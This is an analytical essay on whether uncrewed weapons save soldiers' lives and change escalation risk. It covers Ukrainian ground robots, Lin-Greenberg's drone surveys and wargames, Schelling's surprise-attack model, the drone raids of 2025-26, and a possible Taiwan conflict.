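The 3rd Assault Brigade has a battalion of ground robots. Bidochko reports that about 95 percent of the brigade's robot tasks involve supply or evacuation, and only 2 percent involve combat. An officer quoted in Small Wars Journal in September 2025 gave a lower figure, putting supply and evacuation at 47 percent of Ukrainian ground-robot missions. But in the same article, a soldier from the 3rd Assault Brigade also ranked supply and evacuation first, followed by engineering and then by attacks and fire support.

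Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series* (2026) notes that resupply, troop rotation and evacuation can be as dangerous as direct combat. These jobs are dangerous because drones watch the roads. Trucks can take supplies only part of the way, so soldiers transfer them to pickups, then to motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and finally carry them on foot. Some soldiers have had to walk as far as 25 kilometers to reach or leave their positions.

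In the brigade's figures, about 950 out of 1,000 robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 20 are combat. For a rough comparison, suppose each combat task prevents one casualty. Robots would then prevent more casualties in supply and evacuation than in combat if people doing the same work would have suffered more than one casualty in every 48 trips.

One casualty in 48 trips seems plausible on the worst routes, though probably not everywhere. The assumption about combat is also generous, because a single assault can use many robots. If the 28 robots near Lyman had spared the corps ten casualties, that would have been about one for every three robots. Some robot trips also don't replace a trip by a person. Heavy aerial drones already deliver almost all the food, water and ammunition to some forward positions, and a brigade with plenty of robots may send more supplies than soldiers could have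 carried. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons in January 2026.

Robots probably save most lives on supply routes. This gives only limited support to the US Army's plan for machines to make first contact, because a robot that brings water to a trench is not part of a first wave. An army could adopt Ukraine's supply robots, get much of the benefit, and still send infantry to lead its assaults.

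Evacuation by robot has a drawback too, because it can be slow. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, commanders judged a route too exposed and too heavily mined for an ordinary vehicle, so they sent a robot to collect a casualty about 12 kilometers away. The mission took 12 hours. A Russian drone hit the robot and it briefly lost contact, but the wounded soldier survived. Someone bleeding heavily might not have lasted that long. In that case, a robot would be the better choice only if a faster rescue was impossible or likely to get the rescuers killed.

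### Six robots lost, one soldier rescued

Bidochko also tells of a Ukrainian soldier who was stuck near Russian positions for 33 days. His comrades sent six ground robots to fetch him and lost them all. A seventh got through on a 64-kilometer trip and carried him out alive.

By the usual measures of attrition this was a terrible exchange, but almost anyone would give up seven robots for a person. The robots certainly helped to save one life. They may also have saved the rescuers who would otherwise have gone, but probably not six teams of them, because a commander would most likely have stopped trying after losing a team or two. The soldier would then have died or been captured. The robots' great advantage was that the commander could keep sending them despite the losses.

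Ukrainian officials and units often count more simply. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in a speech that ground robots had carried out 22,000 missions in three months and had therefore saved lives more than 22,000 times. RBC-Ukraine's *Steel instead of soldiers* writes of another company that "the loss of 38 robots means 38 saved lives". By Zelensky's method, the rescue would count as seven lives saved, one for each mission, and by RBC-Ukraine's as six, one for each robot lost before reaching the soldier.

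NC13 claims even more lives saved per mission. *6,000 lives saved and over 400 strikes* (2026) marks the unit's first anniversary by reporting the two figures in its title. For Operation Vivaldi alone, LB.ua's *Командир NC13 розповів яку роль ударні НРК відіграли в операції Вівальді* (2026) reports 94 assault and sabotage operations and about 2,500 lives saved. LB.ua's account comes from Tucha's interview with Zinkevych, *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (2026).

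| Claimed lives saved | What the claim is based on | Lives saved for each |
|---|---|---|
| 22,000 | 22,000 missions of all kinds | 1 |
| 38 | 38 robots lost | 1 |
| 6,000 | Just over 400 strikes | About 15 |
| 2,500 | 94 assault and sabotage operations | About 27 |

Taken literally, the last row means that each operation replaced an infantry attack in which 27 Ukrainians, nearly a whole platoon, would have died. That is very hard to believe. The unit is more likely counting soldiers it did not have to send. 24 Kanal uses the same figure of 6,000 for the infantry that machines replaced in the most dangerous parts of the front. Replacing that many soldiers is a real achievement, but most of them would presumably have survived.

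A better estimate would multiply the number of trips that robots made in place of people by the risk on each trip. The defense ministry counted about 112,000 robot supply and evacuation missions between January and early September 2026. Assuming that one in 100 would have caused a casualty if people had made the trip, the robots prevented about 1,100 casualties, including some deaths. The one percent is a guess, and the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. Preventing 1,100 casualties in eight months would be an excellent reason to buy robots, even though it is far fewer than one life saved per mission.

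### Who is still in danger

Robots have not removed the need for infantry. At Lyptsi, soldiers had to secure the position after robots took it. In *Armored assaults aren't dead* (2026), Axe makes the same point about Vivaldi, where robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers but soldiers in armored trucks had to ride in and hold the ground.

Reuters reporters who visited NC13 found that ground robots struggle with physical obstacles and cannot clear a trench or a building the way an infantry team can. Their report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, adds that Ukraine does not produce enough ground robots to send them in swarms. The Third Army Corps still hopes to replace about a third of its frontline troops with robots by the end of 2026.

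The robot that held a position for 45 days is some evidence that machines can sometimes hold positions as well as help capture them. If that became common, it could spare soldiers who capture a trench the weeks they may then spend in it under drones and shelling. But one case, reported by the unit's own commander, isn't enough to show that this will happen often.

The people who run the robots are also in danger. Reuters found NC13's operators watching the battlefield on screens in a command center in the Kharkiv region, and its mechanics in a cramped workshop near the front. Russia has a special unit, Rubicon, that hunts Ukrainian drone pilots. *Russia's Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone pilots* (Zoria, 2026) reports that the Third Army Corps hunted Rubicon in return during Vivaldi, and that Biletskyi said the corps used drones without limit on every Rubicon position it found. In mid-September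 the corps reported that Rubicon had withdrawn from the area after crippling losses.

An operator is probably still much safer than a soldier crossing a minefield. But killing one skilled operator may stop several machines, so the enemy has good reason to keep looking for operators. Casualty statistics can also omit these deaths. Dykyi's 10-to-1 claim covers the assault units that advanced, so it would leave out an operator killed by a Russian drone in a basement ten kilometers behind them.

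Russian drones also limit how many lives the robots can save. Small attack drones are the "number-one threat" to ground robots, according to the soldier quoted in Small Wars Journal, and units avoid moving their robots in daylight. Ukraine has also had better communications than Russia since February 2026, when the satellite internet service Starlink blocked Russian forces from using its terminals. Noone reports that Russia is working with China on ways to jam Starlink. If they succeed, Ukrainian commanders may have to give some of the robots' jobs back to soldiers.

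Russia also uses ground robots, including old tanks converted into remote-controlled bombs. Almost all the evidence so far about lives saved comes from Ukraine, but these robots may also be reducing Russian deaths in attacks and making those attacks more dangerous for the Ukrainians who have to stop them.

### The missing comparison

Testing whether robots save attackers' lives requires comparing casualties in similar assaults with and without them. The accounts of Lyptsi, Kinburn, Vivaldi and the 28-robot attack describe what the machines did, and some estimate how many soldiers would otherwise have gone, but none gives casualties for comparable infantry attacks.

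The units' own accounts can't fill this gap, even if they are all true, because a brigade has little reason to publicize an attack in which its robots got stuck in the mud. The clearest failure in this record, the defeat of the 28 robots, became known because Russian channels reported it.

Selective reporting can make robot assaults look much more successful than they are. Suppose Ukrainian brigades attempt 20 robot assaults and six succeed. If the brigades publicize all six successes and only two of the 14 failures become known, the public hears of eight assaults with a 75 percent success rate. The true rate is 30 percent, barely above the break-even point in the invented trench assault.

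Commanders also choose where to use robots. If they reserve them for the most heavily mined positions, robot assaults may look worse than infantry assaults even when the robots help. If they send them mainly where Ukrainian drones already control the sky, as they seem to have done in much of Vivaldi, the robots may appear to help in attacks that would have gone well without them.

It is also unclear what the corps would have done without robots. It might have made the same attack with infantry and lost many more people. Or it might have judged the likely losses too high and stayed where it was, in which case the robots made possible an offensive in which some Ukrainians died. That offensive may well have been worth it, since it freed occupied land and made two cities safer. But if nobody would have ordered an infantry attack, the soldiers who might have died in it should not be counted as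 lives saved.

A useful study would compare assaults with and without robots by the same brigade, against similar defenses and in similar weather. It would count everyone killed or wounded on the attacking side, including operators, mechanics and the infantry who went in afterward. It would include assaults that failed or that commanders called off, and would check who held the ground a week later. The shortage of robots could make the comparison more reliable. If some assaults go ahead without robots only because none are available that day, the difference in casualties is more likely to be due to the robots.

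The study would need many assaults because casualties vary so much from one to the next. With the risks in the trench example and robots that succeed half the time, it would take roughly 80 assaults of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. NC13 counts 94 assault and sabotage operations in Vivaldi alone, so the Third Army Corps may already have much of the data it needs if it also kept good records of its attacks without robots.

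## Whether governments attack more readily and retaliate less

Governments may attack more readily with uncrewed weapons, as the threshold argument holds, but a government that has lost only a machine has less reason to retaliate. Such weapons might therefore cause more confrontations while making each one less dangerous. Most of the evidence on both effects comes from surveys and wargames about aircraft, which can be checked against a few real shootdowns.

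### Public support for an attack

In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, a US Army War College study, Walsh and Schulzke (2015) tested whether Americans are more willing to support an attack if it uses drones. They recruited over 3,000 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and gave each person one of 12 invented news stories about a planned American attack in Yemen. The stories varied in whether the attack would use drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, and in whether its goal was to strike terrorists, stop mass killings, punish a threat to oil shipments, or save a government from violent overthrow.

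Readers of the drone stories learned that "no American military personnel would be placed at risk". Readers of the stories about piloted aircraft learned that the targets probably had no weapons that could hit a plane. The stories about ground troops did not mention danger.

Participants in Walsh and Schulzke's study supported drone attacks more than ground attacks whatever the goal, and more than attacks by piloted aircraft except when the goal was to stop mass killings. But the differences were small. Reading about drones instead of ground troops raised support by about as much as the gap between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could tip a closely divided public toward war but probably couldn't make an unpopular war popular.

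Even this modest estimate may be too high. People who read that the government has chosen drones may assume that ground troops would have been in unusual danger. Three later survey experiments repeated the design but told people that the weather had determined whether the attack would use drones or ground troops, and support for the two kinds of attack did not differ. People may also favor drones for reasons largely unrelated to soldiers' safety. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), Walsh and Schulzke note that drones could make attacks more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians.

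Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and a US Air Force reserve officer, has studied both effects. For his dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), he asked 1,609 American adults about a plan to destroy a rival's chemical weapons plant. He varied the type of force and the mission's chance of success. These are the percentages who approved.

| Type of force | Low chance of success | High chance of success |
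|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 16% | 53% |
| Crewed aircraft | 20% | 61% |
| Drones | 40% | 77% |

Using drones instead of ground troops raised approval by about 24 percentage points, a much bigger effect than Walsh and Schulzke found. But a high chance of success raised it by at least 37 points, and more people approved of sending troops on a mission likely to succeed than of sending drones on one likely to fail. Robots that often get stuck or lose their radio links might therefore do little to make a war popular.

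Most research of this kind has surveyed Americans, so it is a poor guide to opinion in Russia or China. Leaders, rather than voters, also decide when to attack, and a small shift in the polls may sway a leader who fears the next election more than one who has already settled on war.

### What officers would do with drones

The choice of weapon mattered more to military officers. In October 2018, Lin-Greenberg gave 78 officers at two US Air Force colleges a similar scenario, in which the rival had also threatened to use chemical weapons on its neighbors. The mission had a moderate chance of success, and there was a 50 percent chance that the enemy would attack whatever force the United States sent.

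Of the 27 officers whose plan used drones, 17 (63 percent) would have advised launching it, compared with eight of the 26 whose plan used crewed bombers (31 percent) and two of the 25 whose plan used special forces (8 percent). The groups were small, but the gap between drones and special forces is too wide to be explained by chance. When Lin-Greenberg asked 303 members of the public the same yes-or-no question, the type of force made no clear difference. He suggests that civilians may not know enough to judge how dangerous each mission would be.

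The officers' answers are probably the best experimental evidence for the threshold argument. They come from people who advise on real operations, and many of them mentioned the risk to American lives in explaining their choice. But advising a commander is different from ordering an attack, and ten of the 27 officers advised against even the drone mission. Some doubted that drones could destroy the plant, and one feared that a failed attack might provoke the use of chemical weapons it was meant to prevent.

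Iran's behavior toward Pakistan fits the same pattern. Iran had hundreds of crewed aircraft able to fly reconnaissance missions but rarely sent them into Pakistani airspace. After Iran built up a drone fleet, its drones crossed the border several times in 2017. Pakistan shot one down that June, and Iran made no public comment. This example covers only one pair of neighbors, and some of the drones may have crossed by accident.

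A comparison of many countries could show whether those with armed drones start more disputes. Lin-Greenberg chose case studies instead, partly because governments publish so little about their drone operations. Even with better records, countries with drones might have more disputes without the drones causing any, because a government that expects trouble with its neighbors has a good reason to buy drones. A convincing study would have to follow the same rivals before and after one of them acquired armed drones.

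Drones also make the other side more willing to shoot. In another of Lin-Greenberg's experiments, participants read about an armed enemy aircraft that flew toward a coalition base in the Middle East and ignored radio calls. Half of the 78 officers read that it was a drone, and 51 percent of them would have shot it down, compared with 10 percent of those who read that it was a crewed plane. Among the 303 members of the public, the figures were 36 and 9 percent.

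NATO countries have recently made the same distinction. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (2025) reports that these countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory. When three Russian fighter jets flew into Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down.

### The Dakastan wargames

The best-known evidence that drones calm a crisis comes from seven wargames that Lin-Greenberg ran at Harvard and MIT Lincoln Laboratory in the fall of 2017 and reported in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). The 28 players had military experience and formed seven teams. Each team acted as a planning cell at an American air operations center and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to the same incident.

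The incident took place in Dakastan, an invented US ally in a border dispute with its neighbor Katunia. Katunian forces shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan with a missile, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned it was an MC-12, a crewed plane with similar equipment, and that all four people aboard had died.

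None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, but none wanted to do nothing either.

- One team recommended a public condemnation and moved later flights away from the border.
- Another proposed a condemnation at the United Nations and threatened sanctions. It also planned fighter escorts for future drones and threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again.
- A third sent a diplomatic protest, put American forces in the region on higher alert and flew another reconnaissance mission.
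- The fourth flew a show of force near the disputed area.

All three teams that lost the crewed plane recommended strikes. Two chose to target military facilities to weaken Katunia's air defenses, and the third planned to attack any forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies. Two of the three also wanted to send troops into Katunia to bring the bodies home.

The players' conversations help explain the difference. Those who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still worried that Katunia would take advantage if the United States ignored the attack. The teams that had lost a crew were angrier, and one officer said "The gloves are off." But even they argued about how far to go. On one team, a cyber officer wanted to move forces into position and wait, an aviator wanted to hit the missile site at once, and an Army officer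 wanted to destroy a whole company of launchers. The team settled on attacking a single site from Dakastani airspace.

Seven games is a very small sample, though the result was as clear as it could have been. If three of the teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they lost, the chance that random assignment would have given the crewed plane to exactly those three is one in 35. The assignment was not perfectly random, however, because Lin-Greenberg put four people who turned up without registering on a team of their own.

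The game had other limits. The players were Americans with military backgrounds, and elected leaders might weigh public opinion and the risk of war differently. Nobody played Katunia, so no team had to deal with an enemy's reply. The drone was an old model that one player called "a mostly disposable asset", and the players lost only one. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if an enemy keeps shooting down drones, especially if the country losing them has few to spare.

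The difference in price probably mattered little. An MC-12 costs about $17 million and a Predator just over $4 million, but the teams that lost the MC-12 talked about its crew and never mentioned its price.

### Losing a plane but not its pilot

The wargame could not separate the effect of losing a crewed aircraft from the effect of losing lives, because everyone aboard the MC-12 died. To do so, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 American officers about a similar shootdown. Some learned that the enemy had shot down a drone, and the others that it had shot down a crewed aircraft whose pilot had died, been captured or escaped. They chose from five responses of increasing severity: no action, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force or a limited airstrike on the missile site.

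On average, officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. This suggests that shooting at a person matters even if the shot doesn't kill. The dissertation gives detailed figures from an earlier version of the study with 78 officers and 1,609 members of the public. In this table, the figures for the public combine answers about militarily weak and strong enemies.

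| What the United States lost | Officers choosing an airstrike | Officers choosing an airstrike or show of force | Public choosing an airstrike | Public choosing an airstrike or show of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft, pilot dead | 57% | 81% | 27% | 47% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot captured | 26% | 68% | 21% | 50% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot rescued | 32% | 53% | 16% | 36% |
| Drone | 21% | 37% | 8% | 20% |

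Each row contains only about 20 officers, so the difference between 32 percent and 21 percent is only two people. The public sample is much larger and shows the same pattern. People are most likely to want an airstrike after a death, but they are about as likely to want some military response after a capture as after a death.

In February 2019, Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter jet and captured its pilot. India reportedly threatened missile strikes, and Pakistan released him before any took place. If the jet had been a drone, India would have had no pilot to demand back.

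The table also shows that restraint is far from certain. More than a third of the officers wanted a military response to the loss of a drone, and one in five wanted an airstrike.

### More shootdowns, weaker responses

Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues in *The Remote Revolution* that drones make confrontations more frequent but less likely to grow into larger conflicts. The book gives three reasons: drones collect intelligence that can help governments avoid a serious clash, drone attacks offend a country's honor less, and leaders respond more mildly when they lose a drone. It adds case studies of American and Israeli drone operations to the wargames and surveys. The publisher overstates the findings by saying they "prove conclusively" that drones are less destabilizing than people think.

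The officers' survey answers allow a rough calculation of whether the milder responses outweigh the extra confrontations. Suppose a country flies an aircraft into a rival's airspace. If the rival behaves like the officers, it shoots down a crewed plane about 10 percent of the time and a drone 51 percent of the time. The country that sent the aircraft then responds with an airstrike 57 percent of the time if it lost a pilot and 21 percent of the time if it lost a drone.

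- A crewed flight leads to a retaliatory airstrike with a probability of 0.10 × 0.57, or about 6 percent.
- A drone flight leads to one with a probability of 0.51 × 0.21, or about 11 percent.

On these figures, each drone flight would be more dangerous than a crewed flight, even before counting the extra flights that drones encourage. Because the rival is about five times as likely to shoot at a drone, the chance of retaliation would have to fall from 57 percent to about 11 percent for the two flights to be equally risky.

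This calculation mixes two scenarios, one with an armed intruder and one with an unarmed plane in international airspace, and all the percentages come from small groups. The drone would look much safer if the calculation used the wargame's results instead of the survey's, because none of the four teams that lost a drone chose a strike. The public's answers make the two risks almost equal, at 2.5 percent for a crewed flight and 2.9 percent for a drone. The calculation also leaves out the crew who die when a piloted plane is shot down. But it shows that milder retaliation alone is not enough to make drones stabilizing.

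### Turkey in 2015 and Iran in 2019

Two shootdowns on the same border are unusually close to a natural experiment. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace. Russia publicly denied losing any aircraft and took no visible action. The next month, Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a Russian pilot died. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria and sent warships with long-range air defenses to the Mediterranean. It also imposed sanctions, discouraged tourism to Turkey and canceled a visit by its foreign minister.

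The two incidents differed in more than the missing crew. Russia could deny that the drone was its own, but it could hardly deny owning the jet once a pilot was dead. The jet was a more valuable weapon. It was also the second aircraft Russia had lost to Turkey in two months, and a government that lets one incident pass may feel it has to answer the next. Even so, both incidents involved the same two governments and the same war, and the contrast between Russia's responses is what Lin-Greenberg's theory predicts. Russia's airstrikes after the loss of the jet, however, hit targets in Syria rather than in Turkey.

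In June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy drone, a version of the large Global Hawk reconnaissance aircraft that cost about $130 million. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike. President Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard and said a crew would have made "a big, big difference". This suggests that the loss of even a very expensive drone may not provoke a strike.

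Trump nevertheless came close to retaliating when Iran shot down the American drone. He wrote on Twitter that he had stopped airstrikes ten minutes before they were due to begin, after a general told him that about 150 people would die, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of a drone. The number of Iranians at risk therefore mattered, as well as the fact that no Americans were aboard the drone, and a planned strike on an empty missile site might have gone ahead. Iran did not shoot down a crewed aircraft at the time, so there is no such case to compare. Trump may also have wanted to avoid a war with Iran in any case.

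Governments do not always strike back for a lost crew. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing 31 people. The United States assembled a large force nearby but did not attack. In most of the Cold War shootdowns of crewed American aircraft that Lin-Greenberg reviews, the United States sent at most a strongly worded diplomatic message. The players in his wargame all recommended strikes after four deaths, so the game probably exaggerates how violently real governments respond to losing a crew, and therefore how much less they retaliate when they lose a drone instead.

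### Deterrence and machine speed

Governments' restraint after losing a drone makes the loss less likely to lead to war, but it also makes drones less useful as a warning. A government might station a ship off an ally's coast so that any attacker would have to kill its sailors and risk a war. An uncrewed boat in the same place would deter attackers less, because they can expect the government to tolerate its loss.

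RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) supports this concern. In a wargame about AI and autonomous weapons, crewed forces seemed to deter better than uncrewed ones, though replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment. To show resolve, players also changed how much freedom they gave their machines. A government that lets its weapons fire without permission may frighten an enemy into backing down, but it also gives up some of its ability to stop a clash from growing.

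The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. RAND calls the study exploratory, and a single wargame can show that something is possible but not how often it would happen. The result points to the importance of time to deliberate, which was assumed in Lin-Greenberg's games. His teams had half an hour to talk, and some changed their minds. One agreed to destroy the missile site that had shot down the Predator, then settled for a show of force because a strike might escalate the crisis. A weapon that returns fire by itself within seconds would have destroyed the site before anyone could reconsider.

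RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals rivals use to deter each other, especially signals that a rival wants to calm things down. Suppose a patrol boat fires a warning shot and turns away. A human captain might see a chance for both sides to back down, but software might register only the shot.

*Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, by the American nonprofit research organization CNA, reviews real operations, mainly to understand how uncrewed systems could affect rivalry at sea. CNA found that these systems could either reduce or increase the risk of escalation. Commanders may hold off on responding when someone threatens a machine because no lives are at stake, and they don't have to send rescuers if they lose one. But they may also be more willing to send machines on provocative missions because no crew is at risk, and a malfunction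 could take a machine into sensitive waters.

Rivals may also disagree about the rules. In 2016 China seized an American underwater drone and called it a hazard to navigation. The United States replied that the drone was a sovereign vessel that no other country could lawfully touch. China agreed to return it and the dispute ended, but the two governments had no established rules to follow. CNA warns that either side in such an incident could cross the other's red line without knowing it existed.

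A government might also show less restraint when the technology is valuable, sending forces to recover or destroy a secret machine even if nobody was aboard. One of Lin-Greenberg's officers said that the wreckage of an extremely sensitive aircraft could justify a commando raid or a strike, but that a Predator's did not.

### Why an invasion is different

In nearly all of this evidence, the country deciding how to respond has lost only a machine. A country responding to an invasion loses people and territory whether the attacker sends soldiers or robots first.

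Suppose robots cross a border and kill 50 guards. The defenders have lost as many people as if infantry had killed the guards. Their leaders are in much the same position as the teams whose air crew died, all of which recommended strikes. If the defenders then fire missiles at the base from which operators control the robots, and kill 100 people there, the attacker has lost people too. After this single exchange, neither government can hold back on the grounds that it has lost only machines.

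Lin-Greenberg argues that countries feel less insulted by an attack from drones. This may be true of a drone that photographs a base or destroys an empty radar station. It is much harder to believe of an invasion, because people who lose relatives and homes are unlikely to care much whether the attacker risked its own soldiers. Drones also did not make the officers in his survey feel safer. Of those facing an intruding drone, 59 percent cited its hostile intent or the need to defend against it, compared with 36 percent of those facing a crewed aircraft.

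He told MIT News that drones are revolutionary in crises "which fall below the threshold of war", but he writes in the book that they do not prevent war. He also warns of moral hazard, because leaders who think drones are cheap may get into more confrontations.

Restraint could still help in the first hours of an invasion if the defenders destroyed every robot at the border and went no further. The attacking government would have no soldiers' deaths to avenge, or to explain to the public if it stopped. But as Gartzke predicts, it could build more robots and try again.

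Small seizures of land fall in between. In *Game of Drones* (2019), Lin-Greenberg notes that China routinely flies drones near disputed islands in the East China Sea to challenge Japan's claims. If China landed robots on an uninhabited island, Japan could destroy them without killing anyone, and both governments might treat the episode as a loss of equipment. The evidence from shootdowns probably applies better to this kind of attack than to any other use of robots to take territory. But governments may also be most tempted to try this kind of attack, because the risk seems low. If the robots were still there a week later, Japan would have lost an island, whereas a country whose drone is shot down loses only a machine. Even the players who had lost only a Predator worried that doing nothing would invite another attack.

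## Whether uncrewed forces reward the side that strikes first

A government that would tolerate the loss of one drone may still start a war if it thinks an enemy is about to destroy most of its forces. Uncrewed weapons could ease or worsen that fear. Drones that can hit airfields and missile launchers without warning make attacking first more attractive, while forces too scattered to destroy in one blow make it less attractive.

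### The burglar downstairs

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked how two sides that both prefer peace could end up at war. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition) opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

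Schelling found that between two people who calculate calmly, these fears do not keep increasing each other until somebody fires. Suppose each side knows how likely the other is to attack for no good reason, perhaps by mistake. If that chance is too small to justify shooting first, both can see this, and neither has anything further to fear. If it is large enough to make even one of them shoot, the other will expect this and shoot too. A small change in weapons can therefore bring on a war if it pushes one side past the point where shooting first seems justified.

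In a simple version of the model, a side loses *a* if it strikes first, *b* if it is struck first, and nothing if there is peace. If the chance that the enemy will attack is *p*, the side loses *pb* on average by waiting and *a* by striking, whatever the enemy intended. Striking looks better when *p* is greater than *a*/*b*. The RAND economist Daniel Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960).

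If *a* is 4 and *b* is 10, a government should strike only if it thinks an enemy attack is more than 40 percent likely. If robots cut *a* to 2, the threshold falls to 20 percent. If the robots are also cheap and dispersed, so that *b*, the loss from an enemy's surprise attack, falls to 4, the threshold rises to 50 percent. Whether robots raise or lower the threshold depends on which loss changes by the larger proportion.

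Suppose two rivals each see a 25 percent chance that the other will attack irrationally, and each should strike first only if that chance exceeds 40 percent. Both wait. If one acquires robots that lower its threshold to 20 percent, it should strike. Its rival then has a strong reason to strike before it does, even though the rival's own forces have not changed.

One country's weapons also change how much its rival stands to lose. Ellsberg's example was a plan to put American medium-range missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. They would do little to deter a surprise Soviet attack, which could destroy most of them, but they would do great damage if the United States fired first. They would therefore lower the American *a* and raise the Soviet *b*, giving both governments more reason to strike first. Missile submarines had the opposite effect because they would survive an attack and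 could retaliate.

Uncrewed weapons can resemble either the missiles or the submarines. In this invented example, countries A and B each start with costs of 4 and 10, and only A buys drones.

| What A buys | A's *a* and *b* | A's threshold | B's *a* and *b* | B's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4, 10 | 40% | 4, 10 | 40% |
| Long-range drones on a few open airfields | 2, 10 | 20% | 4, 16 | 25% |
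| Short-range drones in hundreds of hiding places | 4, 5 | 80% | 8, 10 | 80% |
| Long-range drones in hundreds of hiding places | 2, 5 | 40% | 8, 16 | 50% |

The short-range drones make both countries safer because they can punish an invader but can't reach B's bases. Hiding the long-range drones undoes the harm of buying them, since A's threshold returns to 40 percent and B's is higher than before A bought anything.

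The assumption that a government loses nothing if peace holds also matters. If it expects to lose 2 by waiting, perhaps because its position is getting worse, its original threshold drops from 40 percent to 25 percent, since striking now adds only 2 to its losses while being struck adds 8. If it expects to lose as much by waiting as by striking, it will attack even if it doesn't fear being attacked.

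### Surprise attacks in 2025 and 2026

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 small drones. Ukrainian agents had smuggled the drones into Russia and hidden them in cargo trucks near the bases, two of which were more than 1,000 miles from Ukraine. The agents launched them remotely through Russia's mobile phone network, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* reports that the drones then found and struck their targets independently, using software trained to recognize Russian aircraft.

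Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft and destroyed at least 13. Early images and videos showed at least 11 damaged or destroyed bombers. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* reports that analysts at Jane's, a defense publisher, confirmed heavy damage to at least 22 aircraft. No Ukrainian pilot took part in the raid, but people spent over 18 months preparing it.

Russia's first public response was muted. President Putin told President Trump that he would retaliate, and the raid met one of Russian doctrine's conditions for using nuclear weapons. But in the following days, CSIS found no public sign that Russia had changed its nuclear posture.

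The raid came in the fourth year of a war, so it is not evidence about whether drones make countries at peace more likely to attack. It does show that aircraft parked in the open are vulnerable even deep inside a large country, which raises *b* for any air force that parks them that way. A raid like this is poorly suited to a sudden crisis, because the attacker has to put the drones in place long beforehand. Once they are in place, though, a crisis adds pressure to use them, because the other side may start searching trucks and find them before they are used.

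Israel opened a war with Iran on June 13, 2025, using drones hidden inside the country. Israeli officials said agents had smuggled in the drones and used them to attack missile launchers near Tehran, and that other weapons hidden near air-defense sites struck those sites. About 200 crewed aircraft did most of the bombing, hitting nuclear sites and killing senior commanders. Iran responded with hundreds of ballistic missiles over 12 days, killing around 30 people in Israel. Iran's government counted more than 1,000 dead in Iran. American bombers joined the attack on June 22, and a ceasefire took hold two days later.

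On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. American forces used LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed-136, in combat for the first time. The War Zone's *U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat* reports that a special task force launched the drones from the ground. Defense News' *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (2026) lists the operation's targets as command centers, air defenses, airfields, and launch sites for missiles and drones.

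The first hours of the attack included LUCAS drones as well as precision munitions launched from air, land and sea, Task & Purpose reports. A military spokesman declined to tell DefenseScoop how many of the drones had flown, and the military did not say which targets they hit. It is therefore impossible to tell how much risk the drones spared pilots or whether they cleared the way for crewed aircraft. Iran responded with a broad wave of missiles and drones, according to DroneXL (2026).

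Surprise did not protect either attacker from retaliation, partly because Iran kept many of its missiles on mobile launchers or underground. Striking first therefore still exposed the attackers to significant harm, even against a country with weak air defenses.

Schelling's mechanism is hard to find in these attacks. Israel said it was preventing Iran from building a nuclear weapon, which is closer to the commitment problem in the bargaining model than to fear of an imminent attack. The American spokesman did cite "imminent threats", but a government that attacks first has an obvious reason to say that. Drones made these surprise attacks cheaper or more effective, but there is no good evidence that any of the three happened only because drones were available.

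### Taiwan

A war over Taiwan would give both sides stronger reasons to strike early. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by Thomas Shugart of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that Chinese doctrine emphasizes sudden attack. China's missiles would do the most damage if they caught American aircraft on the ground, ships in port and commanders at their desks. At sea, the larger navy almost always wins when technology and training are roughly equal, but a smaller navy can become the larger one within minutes by firing a surprise salvo.

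If a navy of 80 ships surprises one of 100 and sinks 30, it then leads by 80 to 70. If the larger navy had put the same firepower into 1,000 uncrewed boats, 30 hits would have destroyed only 3 percent of that firepower, and the surprise would have gained the attacker almost nothing. Small boats can't do everything a destroyer does, though, particularly far from shore.

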